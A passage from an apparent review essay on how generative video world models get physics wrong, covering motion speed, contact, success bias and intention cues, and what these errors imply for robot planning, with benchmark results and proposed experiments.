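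The two-ball test rules out footage as the whole cause. Slow motion affects everything in the picture equally, so even a collection of only slowed clips would show balls falling side by side at the same rate. A model might combine one ball's motion from slow clips with another's from normal ones, but then the error would come from how the model combines its examples. A more direct test would train the same model twice on the same clips, once with speed labels and once without.

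### Motion that stretches to fill the clip

The length of the requested video also affects speed. In *Motion Without State* (October 2026), Li, Wu and colleagues studied balls rolling along tracks in nine recent models. In one experiment, they asked four of the models for clips of 3, 5 and 8 seconds, keeping the first frame, prompt and random seed the same. The roll should take the same time in every clip.

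In three of the four models, the motion stretched almost in proportion to the clip. The 8-second clips were 2.67 times as long as the 3-second ones, and the roll took 2.35 to 2.69 times as long. Effective gravity was therefore 5.6 to 7.3 times as high in the short clips. In MiniMax-H3, the ball reached the end of the track about nine-tenths of the way through the clip at every length. In the fourth model, Wan 2.2, the ball moved at the same speed in the 5- and 8-second clips but twice as fast in the 3-second clips. The prompts mentioned the stop at the end of the track, which may have led the models to show the ball reaching it before the clip ended.

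Effective gravity figures for these models mean little without the clip length. The falling-ball results may partly reflect a tendency to stretch a fall to fill the clip. Thozhiyoor and colleagues aimed for 2-second clips, and at Wan 5B's median of 1.24 m/s², a drop from the middle of their height range takes 1.9 seconds. A related version of Wan that generates 5-second clips had a median of 0.22 m/s², close to the 0.20 m/s² that would result from stretching a 2-second fall at 1.24 m/s² to 5 seconds. However, that version also received the final frame in advance, so the match is only suggestive.

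Stretching each fall to fill the clip would also explain why a separate correction for each scene worked so well for Veo 3. If a fall from 1 metre lasts about as long as a fall from 4 metres, the error depends on the height, and a correction calculated for each height will remove it. The evidence therefore fits both this tendency and a prior learned from slow-motion footage.

Li and colleagues link the stretching to these models generating all of a clip's frames together, so the total length can affect the motion from the start. Editing may also contribute, because editors often cut away when an action ends. The main event therefore tends to fill the whole shot in curated video, and a model could learn that pattern even from clips that all play at normal speed. Li and colleagues didn't vary the training footage, so their experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

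The results for rolling balls rule out simple slow motion. A ball on a wavy track that slopes downhill should speed up and slow down with the waves while gaining speed overall. Slow motion would weaken both effects by the same factor. In all nine models, the ball responded to the waves but gained far too little speed from the slope.

### What a wrong clock could mean for a robot

These measurements all come from generated video, so their implications for robots are inferences. Suppose a robot has to catch a cup falling from 1 metre, and its world model has an effective gravity of 1.81 m/s². When the real cup hits the floor after 0.45 seconds, the predicted cup has fallen only 18 centimetres, so a hand timed to meet it at the bottom arrives 0.6 seconds late. A fast controller could correct itself by watching the cup. The planners described earlier take seconds to choose a movement and would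 miss the cup even with perfect physics, so the risk for them lies in decisions they make before anything falls.

If a robot lets go of a cup at first touch during a handover, the cup might start to slip. In the next fifth of a second, a real cup drops about 20 centimetres, but one accelerating at 1.81 m/s² drops less than 4. If the predicted person moves at normal speed, they have plenty of time to tighten their fingers, so the model shows a successful handover when a real cup would fall and break. A planner would then underestimate the risk of letting go early.

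This depends on the predicted cup moving too slowly relative to the hand. If the model slowed everything by the same factor, the fingers would close slowly too, and it could still correctly predict whether they catch the cup. Fine-tuning might create this mismatch, because a robot's log ties each frame to a command, which lets the model learn the arm's true speed. Successful demonstrations contain few falling objects, so they give the model little data for correcting the speed of a fall.

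Stretching an action to fill the clip would cause a different error. If engineers lengthened a rollout from two seconds to four, the predicted person might take twice as long to grip the cup, and the robot would plan to hold on longer than necessary. They could check for this by running the same scene at both lengths and comparing when the fingers close.

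## Contact, collisions and learning by resemblance

A cup that reaches a table should stop there, and a cup at rest should stay put until something touches it. In generated videos, objects break both rules by sinking into surfaces, merging with one another or rising with nothing holding them. Cartoons and film effects show the same things, so training on them is an obvious possible cause. But a model might make these mistakes even if it had seen only footage with accurate physics, and training one on such footage would test this.

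### Training on correct physics alone

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran this control by training video generators on clips from a two-dimensional simulator in which coloured shapes slide, collide and fall exactly according to classical mechanics. The clips had no actors, cuts or effects. Only the software that compresses the frames had been trained on ordinary images and video, and the researchers froze it after checking that it reproduced the simulator's clips accurately.

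The basic tests showed a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling with some sideways speed. The generator received three opening frames, enough to work out how fast each ball was moving, and produced the rest of the clip. The researchers then tracked the balls and calculated

error = average of |generated velocity − correct velocity|.

When the balls' sizes and speeds lay within the range of the training data, the generators did almost perfectly. The error for the rolling ball fell to 0.012 with 3 million training clips, and the tracking software alone accounts for 0.010. When the balls were larger, smaller, faster or slower than any in training, the same generator's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. Extra data didn't reliably help. In a smaller generator, this error fell from 0.433 with 30,000 clips to 0.328 with 300,000, then rose to 0.358 with 3 million.

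Such failures can occur even when the footage is truthful, because the training objective averages the error over the recorded clips and so does not count errors on scenes that never occur in them. Two generators could make the same predictions for every recorded scene and completely different ones for a ball moving faster than any in the clips, and their training error would be the same.

A robot will more often meet familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations, which Kang and colleagues also tested. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as jars, bars and standing sticks, which makes 70 possible sets. People judged 67% of clips of new sets physically implausible when the generator had trained on six sets, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The number of training clips also rose tenfold, but a shortage of clips is unlikely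 to explain the high failure rate, because the generator trained on six sets produced implausible clips of those sets only 3% of the time. The improvement seems to have come from variety, and a kitchen contains far more than eight kinds of object.

### Matching a new scene to an old one

Kang and colleagues then removed parts of the training range to see what the generators did instead of applying a law. One generator was trained only on balls moving at speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0. Given a ball at a speed in between, it tended to speed the ball up or slow it down towards the training speeds, although nothing in the scene pushed the ball. When the researchers narrowed the gap, most predictions became correct.

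In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a generator on clips of balls crossing the screen from left to right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0. It made slower balls go too fast. They trained a second generator on the same clips and their mirror images, which obey the same laws of motion. This one occasionally made a slow ball turn round and roll back, apparently because it had matched the ball to a clip of one moving left. The researchers call this case-based behaviour, meaning that the model imitates the closest training example and has not learned a general rule.

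Closeness to the training examples depended most on colour. In all 1,400 tests of this kind, a generator trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a square right after the opening frames. Tests of other pairs of attributes ranked size second, velocity third and shape last. If real footage works the same way, a blue steel cup might bounce like the blue plastic cups in the training data.

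Some errors arise because the picture leaves out what decides the outcome. In one of the simulated scenes, whether a ball fitted through a gap depended on a difference of about a pixel, and the generator produced a plausible but wrong result. In *Watching Physics*, Holthusen, Linka and Kuhl (2026) found a related limit in videos of compressed rubber, crushed cans and beating hearts. Generative models could recover how a visible surface stretched, but when the outcome depended on the hidden state of the material, their videos could look convincing without being physically possible. Grip force and friction are similarly hidden in a handover, so a cup that is about to slip can look exactly like one held securely.

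### Newer evidence on resemblance

These results date from 2024, and the largest generator had 456 million parameters, compared with 14 billion in DreamZero. Later work supports some of the conclusions and complicates others.

*Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) tested a fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's Cosmos on edited scenes. When the researchers removed the ground, objects often stayed suspended where the ground had been. When they added more objects, the objects melted into a single mass before touching. The paper's simulator, which represents the scene explicitly in three dimensions, handled both changes, even though it had trained only on single objects hitting the ground. How a model represents objects therefore seems to affect its contact errors, whatever footage it learns from.

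The order in which a model generates frames may matter too. *ViDecide* (November 2026) trained video models on puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, and then tested them on larger puzzles than any in training. Models that generated all the frames together solved almost none, while those that generated one frame at a time solved 32% to 51%, which an extra stage of training raised to between 38% and 74%. Kang and colleagues' generators processed all the frames together, which may explain part of their failure. Unlike friction, though, Sokoban has only a few rules, all of them fully visible.

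Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, tested the resemblance account against a rival, in which a model falls back on one default value whenever a request is unusual. Let θ be the requested value of a physical quantity, such as how bouncy a ball is. The two accounts predict

- resemblance: generated value = θ within the familiar range, and the nearest familiar value outside it;
- single default: generated value = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀, where θ₀ is the default and α measures how far the model follows the request.

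They put such requests in text prompts to three older open generators. Eight combinations of generator and physical quantity gave enough usable clips for a comparison, and neither formula predicted the results in any of them. In five of the eight, the value depended mainly on the random seed, which sets the generator's starting noise. With one seed, CogVideoX produced an effective gravity of about 11.4 m/s² for every request between 5 and 15, and with another it produced 7.1. Two of the generators made balls rebound with almost no loss of speed, no matter how weak a bounce the prompt requested.

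This doesn't refute Kang and colleagues, because their generators were given three frames, enough to work out a ball's speed, while these were given only one frame and a description. A generator might make no use of the description and still match the picture to memorised clips, with the noise determining which clip it follows. The scenes were also very plain, and many of the clips contained no measurable motion.

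### Robots and the things they touch

General tests of generated video check broad rules. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a clip one point for each of five laws it obeys: objects don't move without a force, deform irregularly, pass through each other or float, and liquids flow naturally. Robot manipulation needs finer checks, such as whether the gripper touched the cup before the cup moved.

Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WorldPhy*, gave 13 video models 300 robot tasks, each consisting of a first frame from a robot recording and an instruction. A scoring model, trained on human ratings, then judged every clip as passing or failing on six physical dimensions:

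- whether objects and robots keep their identity;
- whether shapes and materials behave plausibly;
- whether joints stay connected and within their limits;
- whether solid things stay out of each other;
- whether contact causes the movement;
- whether objects have support and move as the forces on them require.

All 13 models scored lowest on the last two dimensions, contact and support. Typical failures include an object that rises while the gripper closes on empty space, which makes a failed grasp look like a success, and an object that keeps following the gripper after release. The three best models passed 83% to 86% of the time on these two dimensions, compared with 98% to 99% on keeping solid objects apart. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 58% on contact and 57% on support.

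The scoring model is also weakest on contact and support. On test clips, it agreed with people 70% of the time about contact and 66% about support, compared with 76% to 79% for the other four dimensions. It also gave each of the 13 models contact and support scores within one percentage point of each other, which suggests that it hardly distinguishes the two. The ranking of dimensions is therefore less certain than its consistency across models implies.

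*RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) relies more on measurement. To check contact, its software outlines the gripper and the object and tracks when the object starts to move. A model that interprets images then examines close-ups of the moments when the two outlines are closest. To check solidity, the software reconstructs the objects in three dimensions and looks for frames in which one may have entered another, which Google's Gemini then checks. Three further checks look for objects that appear or vanish, robot links that bend, and rigid objects that change shape.

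The researchers compared the results with human labels on 761 generated videos. They added 130 unlabelled real recordings, which they assumed contained no violations. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a video with a violation gets a worse score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5. RoboProbe averaged 0.894, and Gemini 4 Argon, given 16 evenly spaced frames, averaged 0.828. On solidity, choosing the frames by geometry raised Gemini's score from 0.781 to 0.894, so much of the difficulty is finding the brief moment when something goes wrong. The automatic judge from *WorldModelBench* scored 0.532 on solidity, little better than guessing.

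The automatic checks also flagged 8% to 18% of the real videos, so the human labels are a better guide to how common the violations are. The table gives the percentage of each generator's videos in which people saw each violation.

| Generator | Object moves without contact | Object appears or vanishes | Object enters a solid | Robot link bends | Object changes shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABot-PhysWorld | 36.9 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 75.0 | 32.8 |
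| Cosmos 2.5 | 43.2 | 15.9 | 11.4 | 91.7 | 29.4 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 19.7 | 12.6 | 10.5 | 73.8 | 23.7 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 44.8 | 30.4 | 21.6 | 55.6 | 46.7 |
| Wan2.2 5B | 80.5 | 56.2 | 53.1 | 82.4 | 57.6 |

The first three were built for robots and other physical systems, and they made fewer contact errors than the two general-purpose generators. Training on more relevant footage could explain this, but the models differ in many other ways. HunyuanVideo, a general-purpose generator, was the best of the five at keeping robot links rigid.

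Both benchmarks show frequent contact errors in current models, but they differ on details. Bent robot links are the most common violation in Yang and colleagues' labels, while joints are among the highest-scoring dimensions in Chu and colleagues' benchmark. Chu and colleagues also rank Cosmos 3 below HunyuanVideo 1.5, while Yang and colleagues' labels put the Nano version of Cosmos 3 well ahead of HunyuanVideo 1.5.

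Two results may reflect training on human video. In 95 of the 761 videos that Yang and colleagues collected, a human hand or a different robot arm carried out the task. One would expect a model trained mostly on video of people to show a hand reaching in to finish the job, although the count combines hands and arms. Twelve of Chu and colleagues' 13 models scored lower with grippers than with robotic hands, which look more like the hands in web video. But the gripper and hand tasks came from different recordings, so the gripper tasks may have been harder.

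### Looking real and being right

A model that had learned only how films look could produce beautiful clips with bad physics. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues tested whether models that produce realistic-looking video also get the physics right. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, consists of 66 real experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way, each filmed twice from three angles. A model receives the start of a recording and generates the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the location, timing and amount of movement match the recording, and 100 means the clip matches as closely as a second take of the same experiment.

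The best of the original eight models, a version of VideoPoet that saw several opening frames, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, yet its clips looked the most real. Gemini 1.5 Pro could pick Sora's clip out of a pair only 55.6% of the time, close to guessing. Across the eight models, the researchers found no significant correlation between realism and physics, though eight is too few to rule out a moderate one.

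Sora scored low partly because it often cut to another shot when the prompt asked for a static camera, and the scoring penalised cuts. Motamed and colleagues attribute the cuts to Sora's likely training data. Edited footage is a natural explanation, since unedited recordings contain no cuts. The researchers also saw Google's Lumiere turn a red pool table green, presumably because most pool tables are green. That bias doesn't require edited footage, because a representative sample of pool tables would also produce it.

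Scores have risen considerably since. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, report 50.01 for the model MAGI-1, and 64.50 when software generates several continuations and picks the most plausible. The model could evidently produce better physics than it usually did. *Off-Manifold Refinement* (2026) cautions that having several attempts to choose from helps because the benchmark rewards overlap with one recorded outcome. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (October 2026), which uses a different set of 40 measured tasks ranging from mechanics to electromagnetism, reports 57.76 out of 100 for the best of eight models.

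Prompts also affect the results. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the benchmark's prompts to ask for a realistic scientific demonstration, filmed in real time, with nothing in the scene except what the prompt described. The aim was to prevent cartoonish styles and unwanted additions, such as the hand that Wan 2.2, given an original prompt, put into a shot of a rubber duck that was supposed to sit still. The new prompts improved the scores of five of the six models tested but lowered Wan 2.2's. Some of what looked like poor physics may therefore have been the wrong style of video. The size of that effect is unknown because the researchers also corrected unclear or false descriptions in about a third of the prompts.

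### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies adds or removes animation, visual effects or game footage and then measures the physics. The closest is *Genie* (2024), which trained a model with 11 billion parameters on videos of platform games and gave it sketches and real photographs as starting images. The resulting clips showed game-like behaviour, so a model can apply movement patterns learned from one kind of footage to pictures of another. But the researchers described the clips without measuring their physics and had no matching model trained on ordinary video.

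A direct test would be to train several copies of one generator on equal amounts of video, all with the same number of falls, collisions and grasps. One copy's training set would contain only unedited recordings. In the others, animation, effects shots or game footage would replace a tenth of the clips. A further copy would have the same tenth replaced with different ordinary recordings, since Kang and colleagues' mirrored clips show that even physically accurate changes to the data can alter predictions. People who didn't know which copy made which clip would then count the physical violations in plain kitchen scenes. Rendered clips could reduce violations rather than increase them, since they improved the falling balls that Thozhiyoor and colleagues studied.

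Such a test would need many clips. Suppose objects move without contact in 20% of the baseline's videos, roughly the rate for Cosmos 3 Nano, and film effects raise this to 25%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each copy must generate about

7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090 videos.

Yang and colleagues had about 130 videos for most of their generators. With that many per generator, the rate would have to rise by about 15 percentage points to be detected as reliably. The researchers would also have to repeat the training, because two runs on the same data can differ.

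A cheaper version could use Kang and colleagues' simulator, with a small share of clips in which balls pass through walls. In one dataset, these balls would have a colour that no other balls have. In another, they would share the colours of ordinary balls. If models match scenes mainly by colour, those trained on the first dataset should predict that only the odd-coloured balls pass through walls, while those trained on the second should sometimes predict this for ordinary balls too. By the same reasoning, training a household robot on a cartoon that looks nothing like a kitchen might do little harm, while training it on photorealistic effects in a real kitchen could do much more.

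## Actions that almost always succeed

Tutorials and robot demonstrations show few failed attempts, so when a hand reaches for a cup in them, it usually ends up holding the cup. A model trained on such footage can learn that reaching leads to holding, and it may predict the same result when the robot's grip is too weak or its hand closes too soon. This tendency to predict that an action works when it would fail is success bias, which some papers call optimism bias.

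Predicting success is often correct, as it would be for ordinary grasps if 95% of them worked. The harm comes from making the same prediction for a bad grasp, because a planner then has no basis for rejecting it.

### When ignoring the action costs nothing

Suppose a training set contains only two recordings. In one, a robot grips a full cup firmly and the cup rises. In the other, it grips an egg gently and the egg rises. One model has learned how grip force affects each object, and another has learned only that cups and eggs rise. Both predict the recordings perfectly, so training doesn't favour the first. Their predictions differ only when the robot tries something new, such as gripping the full cup gently.

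Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a general version of this. Let *x* be the context and *a* the action, and suppose that every context appears with a single action, *a* = π(*x*). For any predictor *f*(*x*, *a*), one can define another that uses only the context:

*h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, π(*x*)).

A model that uses the robot's actions to predict the outcome and one that ignores them give the same output on every recording, so their training error is the same. A real network won't necessarily ignore actions, since it may apply what it learned about grip force on one object to another. A video model also has to show the arm moving as commanded, so training favours using the command for the arm, even if the model predicts what happens to a cup from the scene alone.

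When recordings show one action succeeding and another failing from the same starting point, a predictor cannot achieve a low error while ignoring the action. It would have to give both actions the same probability of success, *p*, so its combined error, −ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*), would be at least 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A predictor that uses the action can bring the error close to zero.

If failures are rare, however, there is little to gain from predicting them. When 5% of actions fail, a model that always predicts a 95% chance of success has an average error of

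−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20,

compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50% when half of them fail. In video, even that small penalty competes with the error on everything else in the picture, including the table and the wall.

A model may also use the action but give it too little weight. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, express this as

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action).

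Suppose the scene alone favours a successful lift by 19 to 1. A very weak grip should reverse those odds. If the model treats the grip as only 4-to-1 evidence of failure, the predicted probability of success is still 83% (odds of 4.75 to 1).

### Commands that should fail

*MiraBench* measures success bias by taking recordings of successful robot tasks, such as putting an apple in a crate, and altering the actions while keeping the opening picture the same. The alterations to the commands for GR-1, a humanoid robot, are:

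- weak grip: halve the hand commands from 40% of the way through;
- early release: cut the hand commands to 2% while the robot carries the object;
- carry slip: run the hand commands early, by a quarter of the clip's length;
- shaking: add three cycles of oscillation to the arms around the time of contact;
- wrist tilt: turn the wrists by 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees;
- overshoot: multiply the arm commands by 1.3 during the approach.

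Models that take text instead of motor commands receive a description of the fault, such as a grip of only 0.1 newtons. The benchmark defines its measure as

success bias = P(the predicted video shows success | the real action fails).

Scores range from 0 for a model that always shows the failure to 1 for a model that always shows success. An automatic judge compares seven late frames from the altered prediction with the corresponding frames from the unaltered one. If the object is in roughly the same place and state in most of them, the prediction is counted as biased. The judge's labels matched human labels in 87.8% of clear cases.

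The table shows the results, converted from the benchmark's scores for preserving failure. The models labelled GR-1 were trained further on recordings of the GR-1 robot.

| Model | Form of the action | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Altered predictions judged biased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | motor commands | 14 | 51.3 |
| DreamDojo 2B, GR-1 | motor commands | 92 | 76.9 |
| DreamDojo 14B | motor commands | 18 | 87.2 |
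| DreamDojo 14B, GR-1 | motor commands | 92 | 87.2 |
| Cosmos 2B, GR-1 | motor commands | 68 | 82.5 |
| Cosmos 14B, GR-1 | motor commands | 54 | 84.6 |
| Cosmos 14B, GR-1 | text | 76 | 69.2 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | text | 58 | 12.8 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | text | 92 | 43.6 |
| Happy Horse | text | 96 | 43.6 |
| WanX | text | 70 | 53.8 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | text | 100 | 64.1 |

Training on GR-1 recordings made the smaller DreamDojo far better at ordinary tasks and more biased on altered ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that training on successes improves performance on ordinary tasks without teaching a model what failure looks like. The larger DreamDojo improved just as much on ordinary tasks, but its bias score didn't change. All but one of the bias scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests that each model was tested on about 39 altered videos. With so few videos, a score near 50% has a margin of error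 of about 16 percentage points.

The judge also departs slightly from the definition by checking whether two predictions match, so a model that shows the same failure twice counts as biased. Before its GR-1 training, the larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of ordinary tasks, yet the judge marked 87.2% of its altered predictions as biased, so many of those matching pairs probably show two failures. A model that is bad at the task can also get a low bias score because it has no success to repeat, which is how *MiraBench* explains one of Wan 2.1's results. The paper's human ratings don't settle the ranking, because one table lists Wan 2.1's bias as 50.0% and another lists it as 3.4%.

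### Altered actions that still work

The benchmark assumes that every alteration makes the task fail. Xu and colleagues, who were trying to repair such models, ran the same six kinds of alteration in a simulator, and 1,196 of the 1,680 altered runs still succeeded. *MiraBench* uses a strength of 0.5. At strengths of 0.4 and 0.6, only 14% and 37% of the simulated runs failed. The robot and tasks were different, and the two strength scales may not match exactly, but some predictions that the benchmark counts as biased could be correct.

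Some of the text descriptions have a similar problem. In the example for a tilted wrist, the robot grasps an apple awkwardly and then moves it to place it in the crate, so a model that shows the apple reaching the crate has followed the instruction.

Executing the actions also gives a cleaner test of the models. The released version of *Cosmos Policy* gave a success score above 0.5 to 79% of the 484 runs that failed when executed. The average score was 0.601 for these failures and 0.603 for the corresponding successes, so the model hardly distinguished between them. On another group of tasks, however, it gave a score of 0.5 or less to nearly every action, including 99.7% of the successful ones. In both cases the score is insensitive to the action, which produces success bias only where the model predicts success by default.

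### What happens to an object after a bad grasp

In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how the object moved rather than the final outcome. They took successful grasps in a simulator and shifted the hand, rotated it or changed when it closed. This produced 62,125 trajectories with 96 objects, and 13,577 of the trajectories involve failures such as a push, a slip or an unsuccessful pickup. They also recorded 300 real failures by steering a robot arm through bad grasps of ten kinds of everyday object, and used these only for testing.

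In the simulated test, a model received one frame and 16 actions and predicted the next 16 frames. Tracking software followed points on the object, and the researchers measured how far, on average, those points were from their correct positions. A baseline prediction in which nothing moves had an error of 9.38 pixels on a 640-by-544 image combining three camera views. The errors of five pretrained models ranged from 8.40 to 9.60 pixels, so the best model beat the baseline by only 10.4%, and two did worse than the baseline.

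DreamDojo and LingBot-VA were also no better than the baseline at predicting the gripper's movement. They may have been unable to use the actions in the form supplied, since the researchers added new action inputs to DreamDojo with weights that started at zero. Cosmos 3 Nano's result is more informative because its gripper error was 38% below the baseline's, while its object error was only 3% below. In its predictions, the gripper moved roughly as commanded but the object stayed close to where it started.

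That is a different error from success bias, which would show the object rising with the hand. About half of the 1,200 test clips did not involve failure, and Nano did poorly on those too, with an error of 8.67 pixels compared with 9.44 on the failures. The test is therefore clearer evidence of poor contact prediction than of a preference for success.

Zhao and colleagues then trained three of the models further on 25,600 segments of simulated interaction, 45% of them failure-related. Nano's object error fell from 9.07 to 6.81 pixels. Adding two training objectives, one focused on the area around the object and the other on matching points on its surface between frames, lowered it to 6.51, a total reduction of 28.2%. The reduction was 35.0% for objects absent from this training. LingBot-VA improved by about a quarter, but DreamDojo's object error rose from 9.57 to 11.62.

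Much of this improvement probably came from learning the simulator's robot and scenes rather than from seeing failures, because Nano's error fell by 37% on clips unrelated to failure and by only 21% on failures. A separate experiment, which isolates the effect of seeing failures better, showed that training only on successes leaves a model worse at predicting failed contact. The researchers trained Nano either on successful holds alone or on an equally large set in which half of the clips showed a partly closed gripper failing to secure the object. Training on the mixed set reduced the error on failures of that kind from 12.78 to 10.48 pixels, or 18.0%, but slightly raised the error on successful holds, from 7.09 to 7.33 pixels.

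Another test used 100 pairs of recordings, *A* and *B*, that began with the same picture but continued with different actions. It compared the predicted difference between the two futures with the real one:

error = average of [(predicted *B* − predicted *A*) − (real *B* − real *A*)]².

A model that ignored the action would predict no difference, as the motionless baseline does. Before the extra training, Nano's error was 21% higher than the baseline's. It evidently responded to the action, but the changes it predicted didn't match the real ones. With the simulated failures and added objectives, its error was 31% lower than the baseline's.

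The training also helped on real video. On 100 of the real failures, the squared error between Nano's predictions and the recorded pictures fell by about 14% (a 0.68-decibel improvement). Most of each picture is background and robot, so this doesn't show that the model predicted the slips correctly.

### Testing a policy in a changed scene

A small change to a scene can also turn success into failure. A policy that reliably drops clothes into a basket may miss when somebody moves the basket. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a conventional simulator to find pairs of similar conditions in which a policy succeeded less often under one than the other. They then ran the same policy under both conditions inside seven world models. In tests based on the RoboTwin simulator, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change in success rate.

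Success bias could cause this, because a model that shows success in both scenes misses the drop, but so does a model that shows failure in both. A policy can also fail because of errors in the generated video, for example if the basket vanishes. The Veo simulator that Choromanski and colleagues tested predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved, so world models used to test policies aren't always optimistic.

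### Robot demonstrations or web video?

There is better evidence that a bias toward success comes from robot recordings than that it comes from web or film footage. Tu and colleagues and the teams that built the two failure datasets all describe robot datasets as dominated by successful demonstrations. The experiment with mixed holds and failures shows that changing this balance changes what a model predicts. None of these studies varied the share of successful actions in tutorials or films, or counted the failures in a generator's pretraining footage.

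The most suggestive evidence about web video comes from a *MiraBench* case in which the starting image shows a milk carton on a plate in front of a robot, and the text prompt describes the robot trying and failing to lift it. Wan 2.2 generated a clean grasp and a successful lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to a success prior from training on mostly successful manipulation. It also describes the Wan models as having no robot manipulation data, so such a prior would have to come from general footage, in which people who reach for a carton nearly always pick it up.

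However, the mistake may come from how the generator handles language. Captions usually describe what is visible and rarely mention failed attempts, so a generator could respond to the words about grasping and lifting but miss the word "failed" at the end. Rewriting the instruction to describe the visible result, a hand pulling away while the carton stays on the plate, would help separate the explanations. If the carton then stayed put, the original wording was probably the problem. If it still rose, a prior learned from footage would be more plausible, though the generator might just be bad at drawing a failed grasp.

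A stronger test would train one copy of a video generator on every attempt people made at a set of household tasks, and another on an equal amount of footage of only the successful attempts. If only the second copy generated videos in which the task succeeded after a visibly poor grasp, leaving out the failures would be the likely cause.

### Failures that people want to watch

Web video also includes failures, and videos of people falling off skateboards or driving into garage doors are popular enough to fill whole channels. *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (Epstein, Chen and Vondrick, 2020) presents a dataset of 20,338 clips, more than 50 hours in total, taken from compilations of such videos. Annotators marked the moment when an action stopped going as the person intended, so that software could learn to recognise or anticipate it.

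Web video includes fail compilations, so a model trained on it does get examples of failed actions. But people tend to share entertaining failures, such as a fall from a ladder, rather than a cup turning slightly in someone's fingers. A robot would learn more from the cup, which shows how small errors in contact develop. Fail compilations could therefore give a model too many examples of disasters and still too few of ordinary slips.

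Fail videos can teach a model to expect failure regardless of the action. If nearly every clip of a trampoline filmed on a shaky phone ends in a fall, a model can predict the fall from the setting without attending to how the person jumps. Mixing these clips with tutorials wouldn't necessarily help. In a dataset split equally between tutorials and fail videos, about half of the actions might go wrong, but if the filming style shows which kind of video it is, a model can still predict the outcome while ignoring the action.

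To teach a model that the outcome depends on the action, the footage has to include successful and failed attempts in similar settings. The pouring clips in Something-Something come closer to this than fail compilations do, but a person told to miss a glass may not move like someone trying to fill it.

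## Predicting what people intend and believe

When a robot holds out a cup and a seated person stretches a hand towards it, the person may be trying to take the cup, wave it away or reach past it for the sugar. These movements look alike for the first few tenths of a second, but each calls for a different response. A robot that waits until the difference is obvious may respond too late. *On Encoding Temporal Evolution for Real-time Action Prediction* (2017) sets a more ambitious goal, a robot that passes people tools before they need them.

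The review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) argues that robots working among people have to infer intentions, beliefs and emotions as well as the physical state of a room. No camera records an intention, so a model trained on video has to work it out from where people look, how their faces change and how they begin to move. One can write its prediction as a sum over the possible intentions:

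p(next movement | video) = Σ p(next movement | intention, video) × p(intention | video).

Acting could distort the last term, because performers usually want an audience to understand what their characters want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the people offered a cup want it. In acted clips, 90% of those who want it look up at the person offering it, compared with 10% of those who don't. At home, where people are often watching television or talking, the figures are 50% and 10%. If a person looks up, the probability that they want the cup is 90% in the acted clips and 83% at home. But if they don't look up, a model trained on the acted clips would put the probability at 10%, when at home it is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. The robot would then take the cup away from many people who wanted it.

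### Movements made for an audience

People move differently when they want to be understood. *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing* (Vesper and Sevdalis, 2020) reviews experiments in which music teachers exaggerated the size and speed of their movements for a learner, and pianists playing duets raised their fingers higher when they could not hear each other properly. Handball, rugby and basketball players, by contrast, make false movements to mislead opponents, so a model that learned about intention from sports video might pick up cues that suggest the wrong intention.

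The effect also appears in people who are not performers. In *Communicative intent modulates production and comprehension of actions and gestures*, Trujillo, Simanova and colleagues (2018) asked 40 people to carry out 31 everyday actions at a table, such as pouring water into a glass. All believed somebody was watching through a camera. Half thought this person was learning their actions, and the other half thought the person was learning how the experiment worked.

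The people who thought they were teaching looked at the camera for an extra 4% of each clip. Their hands travelled 0.21 standard deviations farther, so a typical action in the teaching group covered more distance than roughly 58% of those in the other group. The teaching group also took slightly longer. When participants mimed the actions without touching the objects, most of the differences were larger, and the extra time looking at the camera rose to 7%. These effects are small, but both groups knew they were on camera, so the gap between a tutorial and private behaviour may be wider.

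In two further experiments, Trujillo and colleagues asked viewers whether each action was for the viewer's benefit. The viewers relied on the performer's gaze and used the movement only when they could not see the eyes. A video model might learn the same shortcut, which could cause errors on a robot. Tutorial presenters look into the lens while they explain things, and film actors usually avoid looking into it. A robot's camera sits where a partner's eyes would be, so a glance into it may mean the person is ready to take a cup. Neither tutorials nor films contain many glances with that meaning.

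### Posed and spontaneous faces

The largest measured differences concern facial expressions. Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020), in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, compared nine collections of posed expressions with five of spontaneous ones provoked by films or tasks. On seven-point scales, 124 viewers rated the posed expressions as more intense on average than the spontaneous ones (4.53 versus 3.66) but less natural (3.69 versus 4.86). Commercial software analysed 3,812 clips and identified the intended emotion in 70.3% of the posed clips and 44.5% of the spontaneous ones.

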